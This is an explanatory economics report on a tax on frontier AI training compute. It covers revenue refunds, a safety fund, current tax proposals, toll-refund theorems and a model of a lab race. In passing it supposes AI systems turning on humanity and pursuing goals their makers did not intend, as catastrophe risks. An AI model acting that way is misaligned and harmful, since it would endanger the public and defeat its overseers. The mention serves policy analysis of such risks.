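# Can a tax on frontier AI training compute, with its revenue returned, leave every developer and the public no worse off?

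## The proposal and the argument for it

A compute levy is a tax on the computation that companies use to develop and train the most capable AI models. The argument for it draws on an old result from economics. When an activity harms bystanders, a well-set tax can prevent more harm than the lost activity was worth. Everyone, including the taxpayers, can then be better off if the government returns the revenue to the taxpayers and the people spared the harm also contribute money. For AI, the harm is a catastrophe. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the examples of AI systems turning on humanity and people using AI to develop biological weapons. The taxpayers would be the few companies at the frontier, known as labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They would not get all of the revenue back, because part of it would pay for safety research, testing or oversight.

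### Taxing a harm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose action causes it. Arthur Pigou analysed such costs in 1920, with factory smoke as an example, and proposed taxing them. The Pigouvian rate is a tax per unit equal to the harm that one more unit does to others, measured at the efficient level of the activity. The efficient level is the point past which another unit would hurt others more than it helps the person doing it.

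Suppose a bar can put on up to five hours of live music a week (the numbers are invented). The first hour earns it $90 in profit, the second $70, the third $50, the fourth $30 and the fifth $10. Each hour also does $40 of harm to the neighbours by disturbing their sleep. Without a tax, the bar plays all five hours, even though the last two earn only $40 in total and do $80 of harm. A tax of $40 an hour makes the bar drop those two hours and keep the other three.

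| | Bar | Neighbours | Treasury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax, five hours | $250 | −$200 | $0 | $50 |
| Tax of $40 an hour, three hours | $90 | −$120 | $120 | $90 |
| The same, with the $120 refunded to the bar | $210 | −$120 | $0 | $90 |
| The same, and the neighbours pay the bar $60 | $270 | −$180 | $0 | $90 |

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. Only the bottom row meets that standard. The tax on its own is a potential Pareto improvement, because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. This weaker standard is also called the Kaldor-Hicks test, and much ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies only this test.

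When the bar gets its $120 back, it has recovered all its tax but is still $40 down, because it gave up two profitable hours. No refund of the bar's own tax can close that gap. Either someone else has to put money in, or the bar itself has to benefit from the quiet.

Labs might benefit if they all trained somewhat less. Their owners and staff would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. Labs are also competing for a prize that depends on arriving before rivals, and if they all cut back, perhaps none of them falls behind. Whether a tax could leave every lab no worse off depends on how large these gains are and whether every lab gets enough of them.

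The refund also has to be fixed, meaning that it does not depend on anything the taxpayer does after the government announces the tax. If the treasury instead paid the bar $40 for every hour it played, the refund would cancel the tax and the bar would go back to five hours. For a compute levy, the refund rule is the formula that decides how much each lab gets back.

### What the levy would fall on

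In training, software adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Both use the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings, which makes it harder to tax one without the other. Frontier training compute is the computation used to develop and train the most capable models, including the experiments before a big training run. A regulator could measure it in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or money.

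Labs own some of this capacity and rent the rest, largely from the large cloud companies known as hyperscalers. According to the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), hyperscalers will spend roughly $700 billion this year on data centres for all uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a reference case in which a lab devotes 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 45 percent to serving customers and 5 percent to safety research.

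Multiplying the two gives $350 billion a year, which is only a rough guide to scale. Much of the construction serves cloud customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, a data centre built this year will run for several years, and Gan's split is a modelling assumption. Each percentage point of levy on that base would raise about $3.5 billion before labs cut back, and the true figure is probably a good deal lower.

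### Three meanings of "revenue-neutral"

Whatever the levy raises has to go somewhere. Leaving aside the cost of collection, the budget identity is:

levy revenue = refunds to labs + safety fund + payments to the public

If t is the levy per unit and X is the total compute that labs buy, then tX = R + S + P. The safety fund, S, pays for safety research, testing or oversight.

People use "revenue-neutral" to mean three different things, and a levy can easily satisfy one and fail the others. A levy is neutral for the government's budget when the treasury pays out everything it collects, leaving nothing for general spending. It is neutral for the industry when the labs as a group get back all they paid (R = tX). It is neutral for each lab when every lab gets back what it paid.

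Suppose lab A buys 60 units of compute and lab B buys 40, at a levy of $1 million a unit. The treasury collects $100 million, sends each lab $45 million and puts $10 million into the safety fund. The government's budget balances. Lab A is down $15 million and lab B is up $5 million, so the industry as a whole loses the $10 million that went into the safety fund.

If part of the levy pays for a safety fund, the labs together get back less than they paid, so no refund rule can make the levy neutral for the industry. If no lab is to end up worse off, something other than the refund has to make up the difference. Each lab's participation condition is that its position after the levy, the refund and the reduction in risk must be at least as good as its baseline, meaning its situation without the levy.

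Neutrality for each lab also has the same problem as the bar, because a lab that expects to get back exactly what it pays has no reason to buy less compute. The regulator could preserve the incentive by fixing each lab's refund in advance from a forecast of what that lab will buy, but the refund's fairness would then depend on the forecast's accuracy.

### AI taxes on the table in late 2026

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on employers who automate, and five general reforms such as a higher corporate income tax. None of the 34 specifically targets training compute. A cloud computing tax or a chip tariff would make training more expensive, along with everything else that runs on the hardware. Ramzanali wants to tax AI to raise revenue,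 make data centres bear the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check concentrated power, but does not give preventing catastrophe as a reason.

Jobs are the main worry in Congress. On August 6, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). According to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), large AI companies would pay a tax on the tokens they sell (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) or on their revenue from AI products, whichever value is higher. The money would fund a new agency to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and child care. The rates would start at 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on revenue while unemployment is at 5 percent or less, and would increase as unemployment rises,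 according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

Casar did at one point want to count training. In a May 2026 op-ed in The American Prospect, *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, he wrote that the tax should measure the computing power behind both training and use, but his purpose was to stop companies from gaming their token counts. To address the danger of very capable systems, he and Senator Bernie Sanders instead introduced legislation to ban models capable of surpassing human cognition, Common Dreams reported.

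Other lawmakers would tax data centres. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes Senator Ron Wyden's plan to tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators, and Representative Andrea Salinas's bill to charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity of data centres above 1 megawatt. Salinas expects her bill to raise $1.76 billion a year. Senator Warren (2026) has also called for an excise tax on data-centre energy. An electricity tax would charge the same for a kilowatt-hour used to train a frontier model as for one used to store photos. Sanders proposes a one-time tax of 50 percent of the shares of certain AI companies, payable in those shares, to start a public wealth fund.

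Two American labour organisations, the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters, have reportedly proposed a 0.5 percent "AI automation" tax on companies that use a lot of computing power. The source is 金融界's *突发！美国拟向AI巨头加税* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The tax would cover cloud companies' data centres above 20 megawatts and any company that spends more than $10 million a year on cloud and AI computing. The article estimates revenue of $1.1 billion to $1.25 billion a year and compares that with the cost of retraining displaced workers. No union document or American news report seems to support the story, so it is best to treat the proposal as unconfirmed. Even if it is real, the proposal is about jobs, and the tax is small, at $500,000 on a $100 million training run.

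Researchers have mostly shared the politicians' concerns. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, argue for a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. They present it as a response to economic risks, which they think AI safety research has neglected. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on the number of operations each company uses, but as a way to penalise waste.

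The most useful way to sort these proposals is by the three reasons Faivre and Cen find for taxing AI: to correct a harmful activity by pricing it, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to fund the government's capacity to regulate. Most current proposals aim to redistribute. A compute levy with a safety fund would instead combine correction and funding, and its refunds would be meant to undo the redistribution that the levy causes.

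Faivre and Cen discuss a similar tax but do not adopt this design. They write that a tax on inputs often suits harms that arise simply from training a large model, and they suggest frontier training compute as a possible tax base for funding oversight. For catastrophic risk from large models, however, they turn to taxes on windfall profits, partly because they expect firms to restructure around any cutoff in training compute. They acknowledge that a windfall tax does not price the harm at the margin. A lab deciding whether to make its next run ten times bigger would pay nothing for the extra risk.

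A few people have proposed taxing training because it is dangerous. One early proposal, from around the time of GPT-4, was a data tax that would rise with a model's size multiplied by the amount of its training data, above an exempt amount. At a rate that charged $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 45 terabytes of text, a small skin-cancer classifier would owe 73 cents. The proceeds could go to social programmes or safety research. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, thezvi argues for a tax on training runs that rises faster than their size, on the grounds that excessive scaling of training poses the biggest danger.

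The closest current policy idea is from felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*. It combines a hard cap on the compute that a company may use for internal research and development, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs as a backstop. The caps address misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and catastrophic misuse, which could arrive suddenly, and the tax addresses risks that rise more smoothly as models improve. So even this proposal does not rely on a tax to handle the sudden risks, as a compute levy would have to.

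*Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race* proposes the most similar use of tax revenue, in a scheme that also appears in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026). Labs voluntarily join a regulator that arranges cooperation between them, collects a Pigouvian tax based on how much that cooperation speeds up AI, and spends the proceeds on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. This scheme taxes acceleration rather than compute. No published proposal seems to combine a charge on frontier training compute, set according to catastrophic risk, with a safety fund and refunds large enough that no lab loses.

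### Seven premises

Nobody has made the full argument, so it has to be assembled from parts. Seven premises would together imply that some compute levy, with some refund rule and a safety fund, is a Pareto improvement on having no levy.

1. The gains from less compute exceed the losses. Less frontier training means less risk, and it also means later or weaker models, with whatever medicines and profits those would have brought.
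2. Some refund rule leaves no lab worse off. Every lab has to meet its participation condition, including the one that was about to win.
3. The regulator can learn what that rule requires. Labs know their own costs and prospects far better than a government does, and each has a reason to exaggerate what the levy would cost it.
4. Someone can put a price on the harm of one more unit of compute. Without a price there is no Pigouvian rate.
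5. Dearer training compute lowers the risk. Labs must respond by doing less of the dangerous thing, and not by moving abroad or getting the same capability from fewer chips.
6. The revenue covers both the refunds and the safety work.
7. The public gains, once slower AI and any higher prices count against the lower risk.

The first of these gives only a potential Pareto improvement, and it depends on the fifth, because if the levy does not reduce risk, there is no benefit to offset the losses. Someone could accept both, reject the premise about refunds, and still favour the levy. They would have to admit that some labs pay for everyone else's safety, which is how most pollution taxes work.

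Pricing the harm looks like the hardest premise to meet. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* concedes that there is no canonical metric for the quantities that determine its tax rate. A unit of compute also probably does more harm when the leading lab uses it than when a laggard uses it to repeat last year's work. But a tax below the ideal rate can still help. If the bar's tax were only $20 an hour, the bar would still drop its fifth hour, losing $10 and saving the neighbours $40. A regulator who knows that the harm is at least some amount can set the tax at that amount and improve matters without finding the ideal rate.

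The refunds and the safety fund are harder to reconcile, since they compete for the same money. If the treasury spends $30 of the bar's $120 on soundproofing, the bar ends up $70 short instead of $40. The soundproofing then has to be worth its price to someone who is willing to pay for it. The amount of revenue is also a problem. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, point out that a tax which sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. Similarly, the bar's tax collects $120 at $40 an hour and $80 at $80 an hour, but nothing at $95 because the bar stops playing music.

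The number of surveys of AI taxes, including Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026) by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, shows how seriously people now take the subject, but not that a compute tax would serve the public well. Some economic commentators are scathing about the idea. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, briancalbrecht says he thinks it is about as bad as a tax can be by the usual benchmarks of public finance, which are output and total surplus. How much those benchmarks should count depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the tax would reduce that likelihood.

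## Why a tax on harm can leave everyone better off

Refunds alone could not fully compensate the bar. Whether they can fully compensate labs depends on how much the labs' owners and staff value a lower risk.

### The argument step by step

A lab that pays no levy keeps buying compute until one more unit would add nothing to its profit. So the last unit it buys is worth almost nothing to it, though that unit may harm other people as much as any other. A small cut in compute therefore costs the lab almost nothing and spares others a real harm. Each further cut costs the lab more than the one before. A levy at the Pigouvian rate makes the lab stop cutting when it would lose as much from the next cut as others would gain.

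The tax and refunds move money between the labs, the public and the treasury, so they cancel out when you add up everyone's gains and losses, apart from the cost of collection. The only other effect on the total comes from using less compute, and at the Pigouvian rate that effect is positive.

To turn this potential Pareto improvement into an actual one, the government has to pay each loser enough to leave it as well off as it would be without the tax. The total gains are necessarily large enough to cover these payments, but the government may not be able to collect enough of them, because much of the gain may be extra safety for people who don't pay the tax.

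### One lab's participation condition

Write c for a lab's own compute, X for the compute of all labs together and t for the levy per unit. Let B(c) be the lab's profit from its own compute before the levy, and let D(X) be the harm that its owners and staff expect from everyone's compute, valued in money. The lab's refund is r, and c₀ and X₀ are the amounts of compute at the baseline. The lab is no worse off if

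B(c) − tc + r − D(X) ≥ B(c₀) − D(X₀)

Rearranging to isolate the refund gives

r ≥ tc + [B(c₀) − B(c)] − [D(X₀) − D(X)]

The refund has to cover the tax the lab paid plus the profit it gave up, minus what the lower risk is worth to the lab. For the bar, that last amount was zero, because its music did not harm the bar itself.

If the treasury returns all the revenue, the labs as a group avoid a loss only if the lower risk is worth at least as much to them as the profits they gave up. The benefit they need from lower risk rises by a dollar for every dollar the treasury diverts to a safety fund, unless the fund's work itself makes the labs safer, and falls by a dollar for every dollar the public pays them.

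B(c) leaves out whatever a lab gains when its rivals slow down. In a race, that could be worth a lot.

### Three identical labs

Suppose three identical labs each earn 12c − c² billion dollars from using c units of compute (the numbers are invented). Each unit a lab uses also does $1 billion of harm to every lab, including itself, and $3 billion to the public. When a lab decides whether to buy another unit, it counts the $1 billion of harm to itself but ignores the $2 billion to the other two labs and the $3 billion to the public. The Pigouvian tax rate, which equals the harm the lab ignores, is therefore $5 billion per unit.

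| Levy per unit | Compute per lab | Revenue | Each lab, with all revenue refunded equally | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 19.25 | −49.5 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 27 | 20.25 | −40.5 | 20.25 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 42 | 19.25 | −31.5 | 26.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 45 | 18 | −27 | 27 |

Without a tax, each lab uses 5.5 units of compute. If one lab cut its use from 5.5 to 5.4, it would lose 0.01 and everyone else together would gain 0.5. If it cut from 3.1 to 3.0, it would lose 0.49 and the others would still gain 0.5, so about 3 units is the right place to stop cutting.

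The full rate of 5 gets the labs there, but it leaves each lab 1.25 below its baseline even after the refund. Each lab pays 15 in levy, gives up 8.75 of profit and gains 7.5 from the lower risk, so it needs a refund of 16.25 to break even. An equal share of the revenue is only 15. The public gains 22.5, so it could pay the three labs the missing 3.75 and still be 18.75 better off than without the levy.

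At a rate of 2, each lab ends up 1 better off than before the tax, with no payment beyond its share of the revenue. The treasury could keep 3 of the 27 it collects without leaving any lab worse off. The labs do best at this rate because it equals the harm that a unit bought by one lab does to the other two. They would choose the same rate themselves if they could make a binding deal and ignore the public.

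Above a tax rate of 2, each further cut in compute benefits the public but reduces what the labs gained from restraining each other. At a rate of 4, where each lab uses 3.5 units, that gain falls to zero. Up to that rate, refunding all the revenue can leave the labs no worse off than they were without the tax. At higher rates, the public also has to pay the labs to keep them from losing out.

In this example, the public's refusal would hardly matter, because a government that stopped at 4 would still get 18 of the 18.75 available. But I assumed that labs bear half of the total harm, which is generous. If each unit did only 0.1 of harm to each lab, and still 3 to the public, the labs would start at 5.95 units each. Full refunds would then leave them no worse off only down to 5.75, which would capture less than a quarter of the available gain. A catastrophe that killed large numbers of people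 would mostly kill people who don't work for or own a frontier lab, so the second set of numbers looks more realistic, at least before counting what labs gain from a slower race.

### Tolls that leave every driver better off

Economists have worked out the refund problem most fully for roads, where the people who pay the toll are also the people stuck in traffic. Suppose 60 drivers can choose between two roads. The long road always takes 60 minutes, and the short road takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2023) uses this layout in a proof, with different numbers. With no toll, all 60 drivers end up on the short road, and each trip takes an hour.

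If the short road then charges a toll worth 30 minutes of a driver's time, half the drivers move to the long road, and the other half pay the toll and get through in 30 minutes. Everyone still gives up 60 minutes, counting the toll as time, but the toll has raised money worth 30 × 30 = 900 minutes. Shared equally among all the drivers, that is worth 15 minutes each, so everyone's total drops from 60 minutes to 45.

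Jalota and colleagues state the general rule for drivers who differ in income, destination and how much they value their time. If a toll lowers the total cost of travel time, each driver in group g can receive

refund = (cost with the toll − cost without it) + a share of the total saving

The bracketed term leaves the driver as well off as before the toll, and the share is a gain on top of that. The refunds add up to exactly the toll revenue. Across all drivers, they equal the new time cost plus the toll, minus the old time cost, plus the time saving. The saving is the old time cost minus the new one, so the time costs cancel and only the toll remains. By the paper's Proposition 1, the government can also choose the shares so that inequality doesn't increase.

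The rule builds on *Pareto-improving congestion pricing and revenue refunding with multiple user classes*, in which Guo and Yang (2010) proved that such refunds exist if and only if the toll reduces the total cost of travel in money terms. For the three labs, this means refunds can leave each of them no worse off only while their combined payoff, not counting the public's, is at least as high as it was before the levy. That is why refunds stop being enough at 3.5 units.

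The proofs assume that no single driver affects traffic, that everyone still makes the trip, and that the government knows each group's characteristics. Jalota and colleagues describe their results as theoretical limits on what is possible with perfect information.

The assumption that everyone still makes the trip is a poor fit for a compute levy, which is meant to reduce training. Guo and Yang (2014) drop that assumption in *Pareto-Improving Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding with Elastic Demand*, but assume instead that all drivers value time equally. In their model of a single road, the government pays the same refund to everyone who drove before the toll, including those who then give up driving. The refund equals the rise in the full cost of a trip, counting both time and toll.

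Suppose 600 people use a free road and each trip takes time worth $6. A $4 toll cuts traffic to 400, and each trip now takes time worth only $4. For those who still drive, the time and toll together come to $8, which is $2 more than before, so the government gives each of the 600 original drivers $2. Those who still drive break even. Those who stopped come out ahead, because they valued the trip at less than $8 and so lost less than $2 by giving it up. The toll raises $1,600 and the refunds total $1,200, so the government has $400 left.

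Guo and Yang prove that some money is always left over after the refunds, as long as total travel time rises at an increasing rate with traffic and the toll doesn't push traffic below the efficient level. In the example, the efficient level is 400 drivers. An $8 toll would cut traffic to 200 and raise $1,600, but the refunds would cost $2,400.

A surplus like that might fund AI safety work. In the example of the three labs, the treasury kept 3 of the 27 it collected at a rate of 2. A road authority can work out what refund to pay by measuring how long trips take before and after a toll, without knowing anything else about demand. But a government could not work out a lab's refund this way, because nobody can measure how far a levy has reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

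Even on roads, toll refunds are sometimes too small to compensate every driver. Nie and Liu (2010), in *Existence of self-financing and Pareto-improving congestion pricing*, prove that a toll can fund itself and leave no driver worse off for some distributions of drivers' value of time, but not for all. In the other cases, outside subsidies may be necessary even if drivers get back every dollar of toll. For labs, that subsidy would have to come from the public.

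### Taxes that treat everyone alike

Tailored refunds require a lot of information and invite lobbying, but a government can sometimes do without them. *Pareto improving taxes* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2008) proves that in almost every economy with separable externalities, some package of anonymous taxes on goods makes everybody better off. "Anonymous" means that everyone faces the same tax rates and gets the same refund. "Separable" means that other people's consumption affects how well off I am but not what I choose to buy, as when a neighbour's smoke annoys me without changing my shopping.

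The theorem also requires more goods than consumers, so that the government has enough tax rates to adjust. With L goods, it can set L − 1 tax rates, since one good serves as the unit of account. The rates determine the revenue and therefore the equal refund, so the refund is not a separate choice. Each tax rate changes prices, which changes what people buy and how much they harm or help one another. To raise the welfare of all I consumers at once, the government generally needs at least I independent choices, so L − 1 must be at least I.

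Nguyen, Bonnisseau and del Mercato (2025), in *Pareto improving taxes with externalities*, give an example with two people and two goods in which the government can set only one tax rate. Whatever rate it picks, one person ends up as well off as before and the other slightly worse off. Slightly changing the two people's preferences doesn't fix this.

They also extend the original theorem to allow externalities to affect what people buy, within limits, and to cover cases where there are too many people for equal refunds to work. In those cases, the government can help everyone by giving each person a different refund, or by keeping refunds equal and varying tax rates from person to person. With different refunds, it needs to tax only the harmful goods, such as fuel or alcohol. The published version, *Pareto improving taxes with non-separable externalities* (2026), counts types of consumer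 rather than individuals, which makes the condition less demanding.

*A comment on "Pareto improving taxes"* (Leventides and Michelacakis, 2016), posted to an open archive of economics papers, argues that the original theorem fails whenever there are only two consumers, however many goods they trade. If so, the worked example in the original paper is also wrong. But Nguyen and colleagues prove the theorem for any case with fewer people than goods, which includes two people and three goods, so the two claims cannot both be right about the same model.

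The difference seems to come from how people treat their refunds. Suppose one person buys a good from the other, the tax is $2 a unit, and each gets half the revenue. Leventides and Michelacakis model each person's refund as growing with that person's own trade. The buyer then gets $1 back on every unit bought, and the seller gets $1 on every unit sold. Both effectively trade at $1 above the seller's listed price, so the tax changes nothing. Nguyen and colleagues use the original paper's model, in which people treat the refund as fixed, whatever they trade. The buyer then counts the full $2 when deciding whether to buy another unit, so the tax changes what people trade. On that assumption the theorem holds, and the comment is best read as a warning about refunds that rise with the recipient's own behaviour.

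The most useful idea to carry over to a compute levy is counting the government's choices. A levy with one rate and equal refunds gives the government a single choice. That was enough for three identical labs at a rate of 2, because identical labs have identical interests. If the labs differed, the government would need to give them different refunds, which is the case where Nguyen and colleagues allow it to tax only the harmful good.

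The theorem is otherwise more limited than its title suggests. It covers only economies in which consumers trade goods they already own, with no firms and no production. It applies to small taxes, and it shows that a package that makes everyone better off exists without identifying it. "Almost every economy" also allows exceptions. In another example from Nguyen and colleagues, two of three people care about their consumption relative to each other in such a way that one's gain is always the other's loss, so no policy can help both. Two labs that cared only about which of them finished first would be in the same position.

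### Paying through the income tax

When refunds run out, the public has to pay, and a government would normally raise that money through general taxation. But higher income taxes discourage work, and a tax on a harmful good may hit poorer people hardest. Kaplow (2006), in *Optimal Control of Externalities in the Presence of Income Taxation*, shows that a government can avoid both problems under certain conditions. Whenever its taxes on goods don't match the harms, it can switch to Pigouvian rates, which do, and adjust the income tax to make everyone strictly better off.

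His proof follows the money in three stages, which a tax on petrol can illustrate:

1. The new tax takes effect, but people go on buying as much petrol as before. The government cuts each income group's income tax by exactly what that group now pays at the pump. Its total revenue doesn't change.
2. People respond to the higher price by driving less and spending the money on things they now prefer. They could have stuck with their old purchases, so they must be better off. The government raises the income tax just enough to absorb that gain, and this leaves it with a surplus.
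3. The air gets cleaner. The government raises the income tax again, by as much as the cleaner air is worth to people. It has also lost petrol tax revenue because people buy less. The two amounts are equal, because the tax on each litre equals the harm that each litre does.

Everyone is now as well off as at the start, and the government still has the surplus from the second stage. Returning that surplus makes everyone better off. Nobody has a reason to work less, because the adjusted income tax leaves the reward for each level of effort unchanged.

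The third stage matters most for AI because it makes the people who benefit from the lower risk pay for it. In the three-lab example, the public's gain of 22.5 from extra safety would be worth taxing in the same way, with 3.75 of it going to the labs.

Kaplow assumes that how hard people work doesn't affect how they divide their spending between goods. He also assumes that people have the same tastes, that producer prices stay constant and that the government can reshape the income tax freely. A partial move toward Pigouvian rates can also leave everyone better off, but this requires further assumptions, such as that a change in the level of harm doesn't itself change what people buy.

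The hardest part of the AI case is compensating companies and their shareholders, a problem Kaplow's model leaves out by assuming constant producer prices. In the model, a good sells for what it costs to make, so no company earns profits that the tax could reduce. All the losers are consumers, and changes to the income tax can compensate them. The main losers from a compute levy would be a handful of companies and their shareholders, many of them abroad, and adjusting one country's income tax would not compensate them all.

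Jacquet and Lehmann (2025), in *Production Regulation Principles and Tax Reforms*, come closer to this situation. They allow for market power and for harms that arise in production, and they list taxes on robots and AI among the policies their analysis covers. They find that a policy that raises total output can leave everyone better off if the government can also change taxes to cancel the policy's effects on what people earn from each kind of work or asset. Often it can't. For example, a country that taxes only the sum of a person's labour income may have no way to compensate one occupation without also paying others. A compute levy might lower the pay of AI researchers and the returns on chips and data centres, and the government would need to be able to adjust taxes on each of these separately. It would also have to count a lower risk of catastrophe as part of output, since ordinary output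 would probably fall.

Compensation is also difficult because people's tastes differ. Kaplow gives the example of a tax on chocolate ice cream but not vanilla. The government can compensate people at each income level on average, but keen chocolate eaters may still lose. With millions of people, he writes, true Pareto improvements "rarely if ever exist". Sallee reaches a similar conclusion from data on petrol taxes in *Pigou Creates Losers*. There are few enough frontier labs that a government could negotiate with each one. The public is too large and varied for that, so "no worse off" can realistically apply to it only on average or by broad group.

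### What a compute levy would have to assume

All these results depend on someone knowing the size of the harm. In the three-lab example, a government that believed each unit did 10 of harm to others, when the true figure was 5, would cut compute to 0.5 units per lab. The total would fall back to 8.25, the same as with no levy. Any rate between 0 and 10 does some good, so the government has a wide margin for error, but only because the harm in the example rises steadily with compute. The road models likewise assume that travel times rise smoothly with traffic. If the danger from AI jumps once systems reach some level of ability, the harm from one more unit could be close to zero until systems approach that level, and then enormous.

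Money must also be able to make up for the losses. The formulas measure profit, refunds and the chance of dying in a catastrophe in dollars. That may be reasonable for shareholders, but it is less obviously so for a founder whose main goal is to build the first system of its kind, and who might turn down any refund a government could afford.

The road models exclude newcomers from refunds. Guo and Yang's model pays only people who drove before the toll, and it caps the payment so that nobody would take up driving to get it. It also assumes that people don't drive more beforehand in the hope of a larger refund. New AI labs are harder to exclude fairly, because they would pay a levy that their established rivals largely got back. But if new labs did get a refund, companies would have a reason to set up labs just to collect it. And if the refund depended on past compute use, existing labs that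 saw the levy coming would have good reason to buy more compute first.

The theorems also assume that each participant is too small to affect prices or the size of the refund, which is far from true with three labs. Suppose the government refunds a third of the revenue to each lab. A lab that pays 5 in tax on another unit then gets 1.67 back, so the tax works like one of 3.33, and each lab uses about 3.8 units instead of 3. The government would have to charge 7.5 to get the effect of 5. Alternatively, it could keep the tax at 5 and, as in the bar example, fix the refund in advance, here at 15 per lab. Jalota and colleagues prove that their best schemes still work when groups of drivers take their refunds into account, but those drivers can change only their route, not how much they travel.

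Large buyers can also affect prices. If the tax led labs to buy fewer chips, chipmakers might charge less and so bear part of its cost. They would get no refund unless the government included them among the parties it promised to protect.

In these models, the government always collects the levy and pays it out as announced. A real lab would pay the levy this year in return for refunds that a later government could reduce, delay or spend on something else. The public would also have to trust the arrangement, because at the full rate it pays the labs up front for a reduction in risk that it can't observe. A lab that put the chance of getting its refund at 80 percent would value a promised 15 at 12. At a rate of 2, where each lab would gain 1 if the refund were certain, the same doubt would cut the value of its refund from 9 to 7.2, and the lab would expect to end up worse off than with no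 levy.

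## The favourable case of identical labs in a race

The earlier three-lab example left out what labs gain in a race when their rivals slow down. That gain makes a levy easier for them to accept.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race of this kind in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper does not study a levy, but its equations are enough to derive one.

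### Three equal labs

The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, three identical labs each choose a fixed share of their compute to put into capability research, which makes models more powerful. Each lab also puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

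A lab that cuts the share of its compute spent on research from 50 to 25 percent finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only 4.1 months because a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast, and because computing capacity doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so the slower lab reaches the later stages with more chips.

Speed is dangerous in this model because safety knowledge takes time to build. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety by the time its models are most dangerous. It also spends longer running dangerous models, so under some other assumptions delay would add risk.

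A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If they avoid one, each lab ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. A lab's expected stake is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

The first factor is the chance of getting through the takeoff period without a catastrophe. When all three labs go at the same speed, each contributes a third of the cumulative hazard H. The second factor discounts for the wait of T months, at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month. In the third factor, p is the lab's chance of winning the prize.

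That chance depends only on who is ahead and by how much. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival matters. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, which gives a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three were level. If every lab arrived a month later, no lab's odds would change.

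### How much too fast they go

Gan measures the benefit of delay by the "value of a month", V, which is how much the cumulative hazard falls if all the labs take one month longer. Labs acting together would accept another month of delay whenever V was at least r, since the wait would be their only loss.

A lab deciding alone sees a worse bargain. By slowing down, it removes only its own third of the danger, yet it bears the full cost of waiting and falls behind its rivals. With N labs, it accepts the delay only if

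V/N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1)/N

π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which Gan sets at one half. Multiplying through by N gives a hurdle of Nr + κπ(N − 1), or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle for the labs as a group.

Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their combined stake. The table gives both outcomes for two assumptions about how dangerous a full-speed takeoff would be. The expected stakes and the 48 months are this reference's own calculations from Gan's equations. A stake of 1 is what a lab would be worth, averaged over winning and losing the prize, if it finished immediately and safely.

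| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Expected stake per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, high danger | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 0.24 |
| Common rule, high danger | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 0.79 |
| Race, lower danger | 50% | 18 months | 25% | 0.72 |
| Common rule, lower danger | 0.72% | 48 months | 4% | 0.85 |

If capacity doubles every six months, it grows almost 2,900-fold in 69 months, so even a research share of 0.06 percent would then exceed the lab's entire starting capacity. I doubt investors would keep paying for that growth while models barely improved, so I read the 69 months as a limiting case. Gan also works out the best common rule that delays the labs by at most 12 months. It cuts the research share to 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent, and would still double each lab's expected stake, to about 0.49.

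Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put 50 percent of their compute into research, so the model assumes the speed of the race and cannot be used to test whether labs really race this hard. The model also holds safety effort fixed and leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race.

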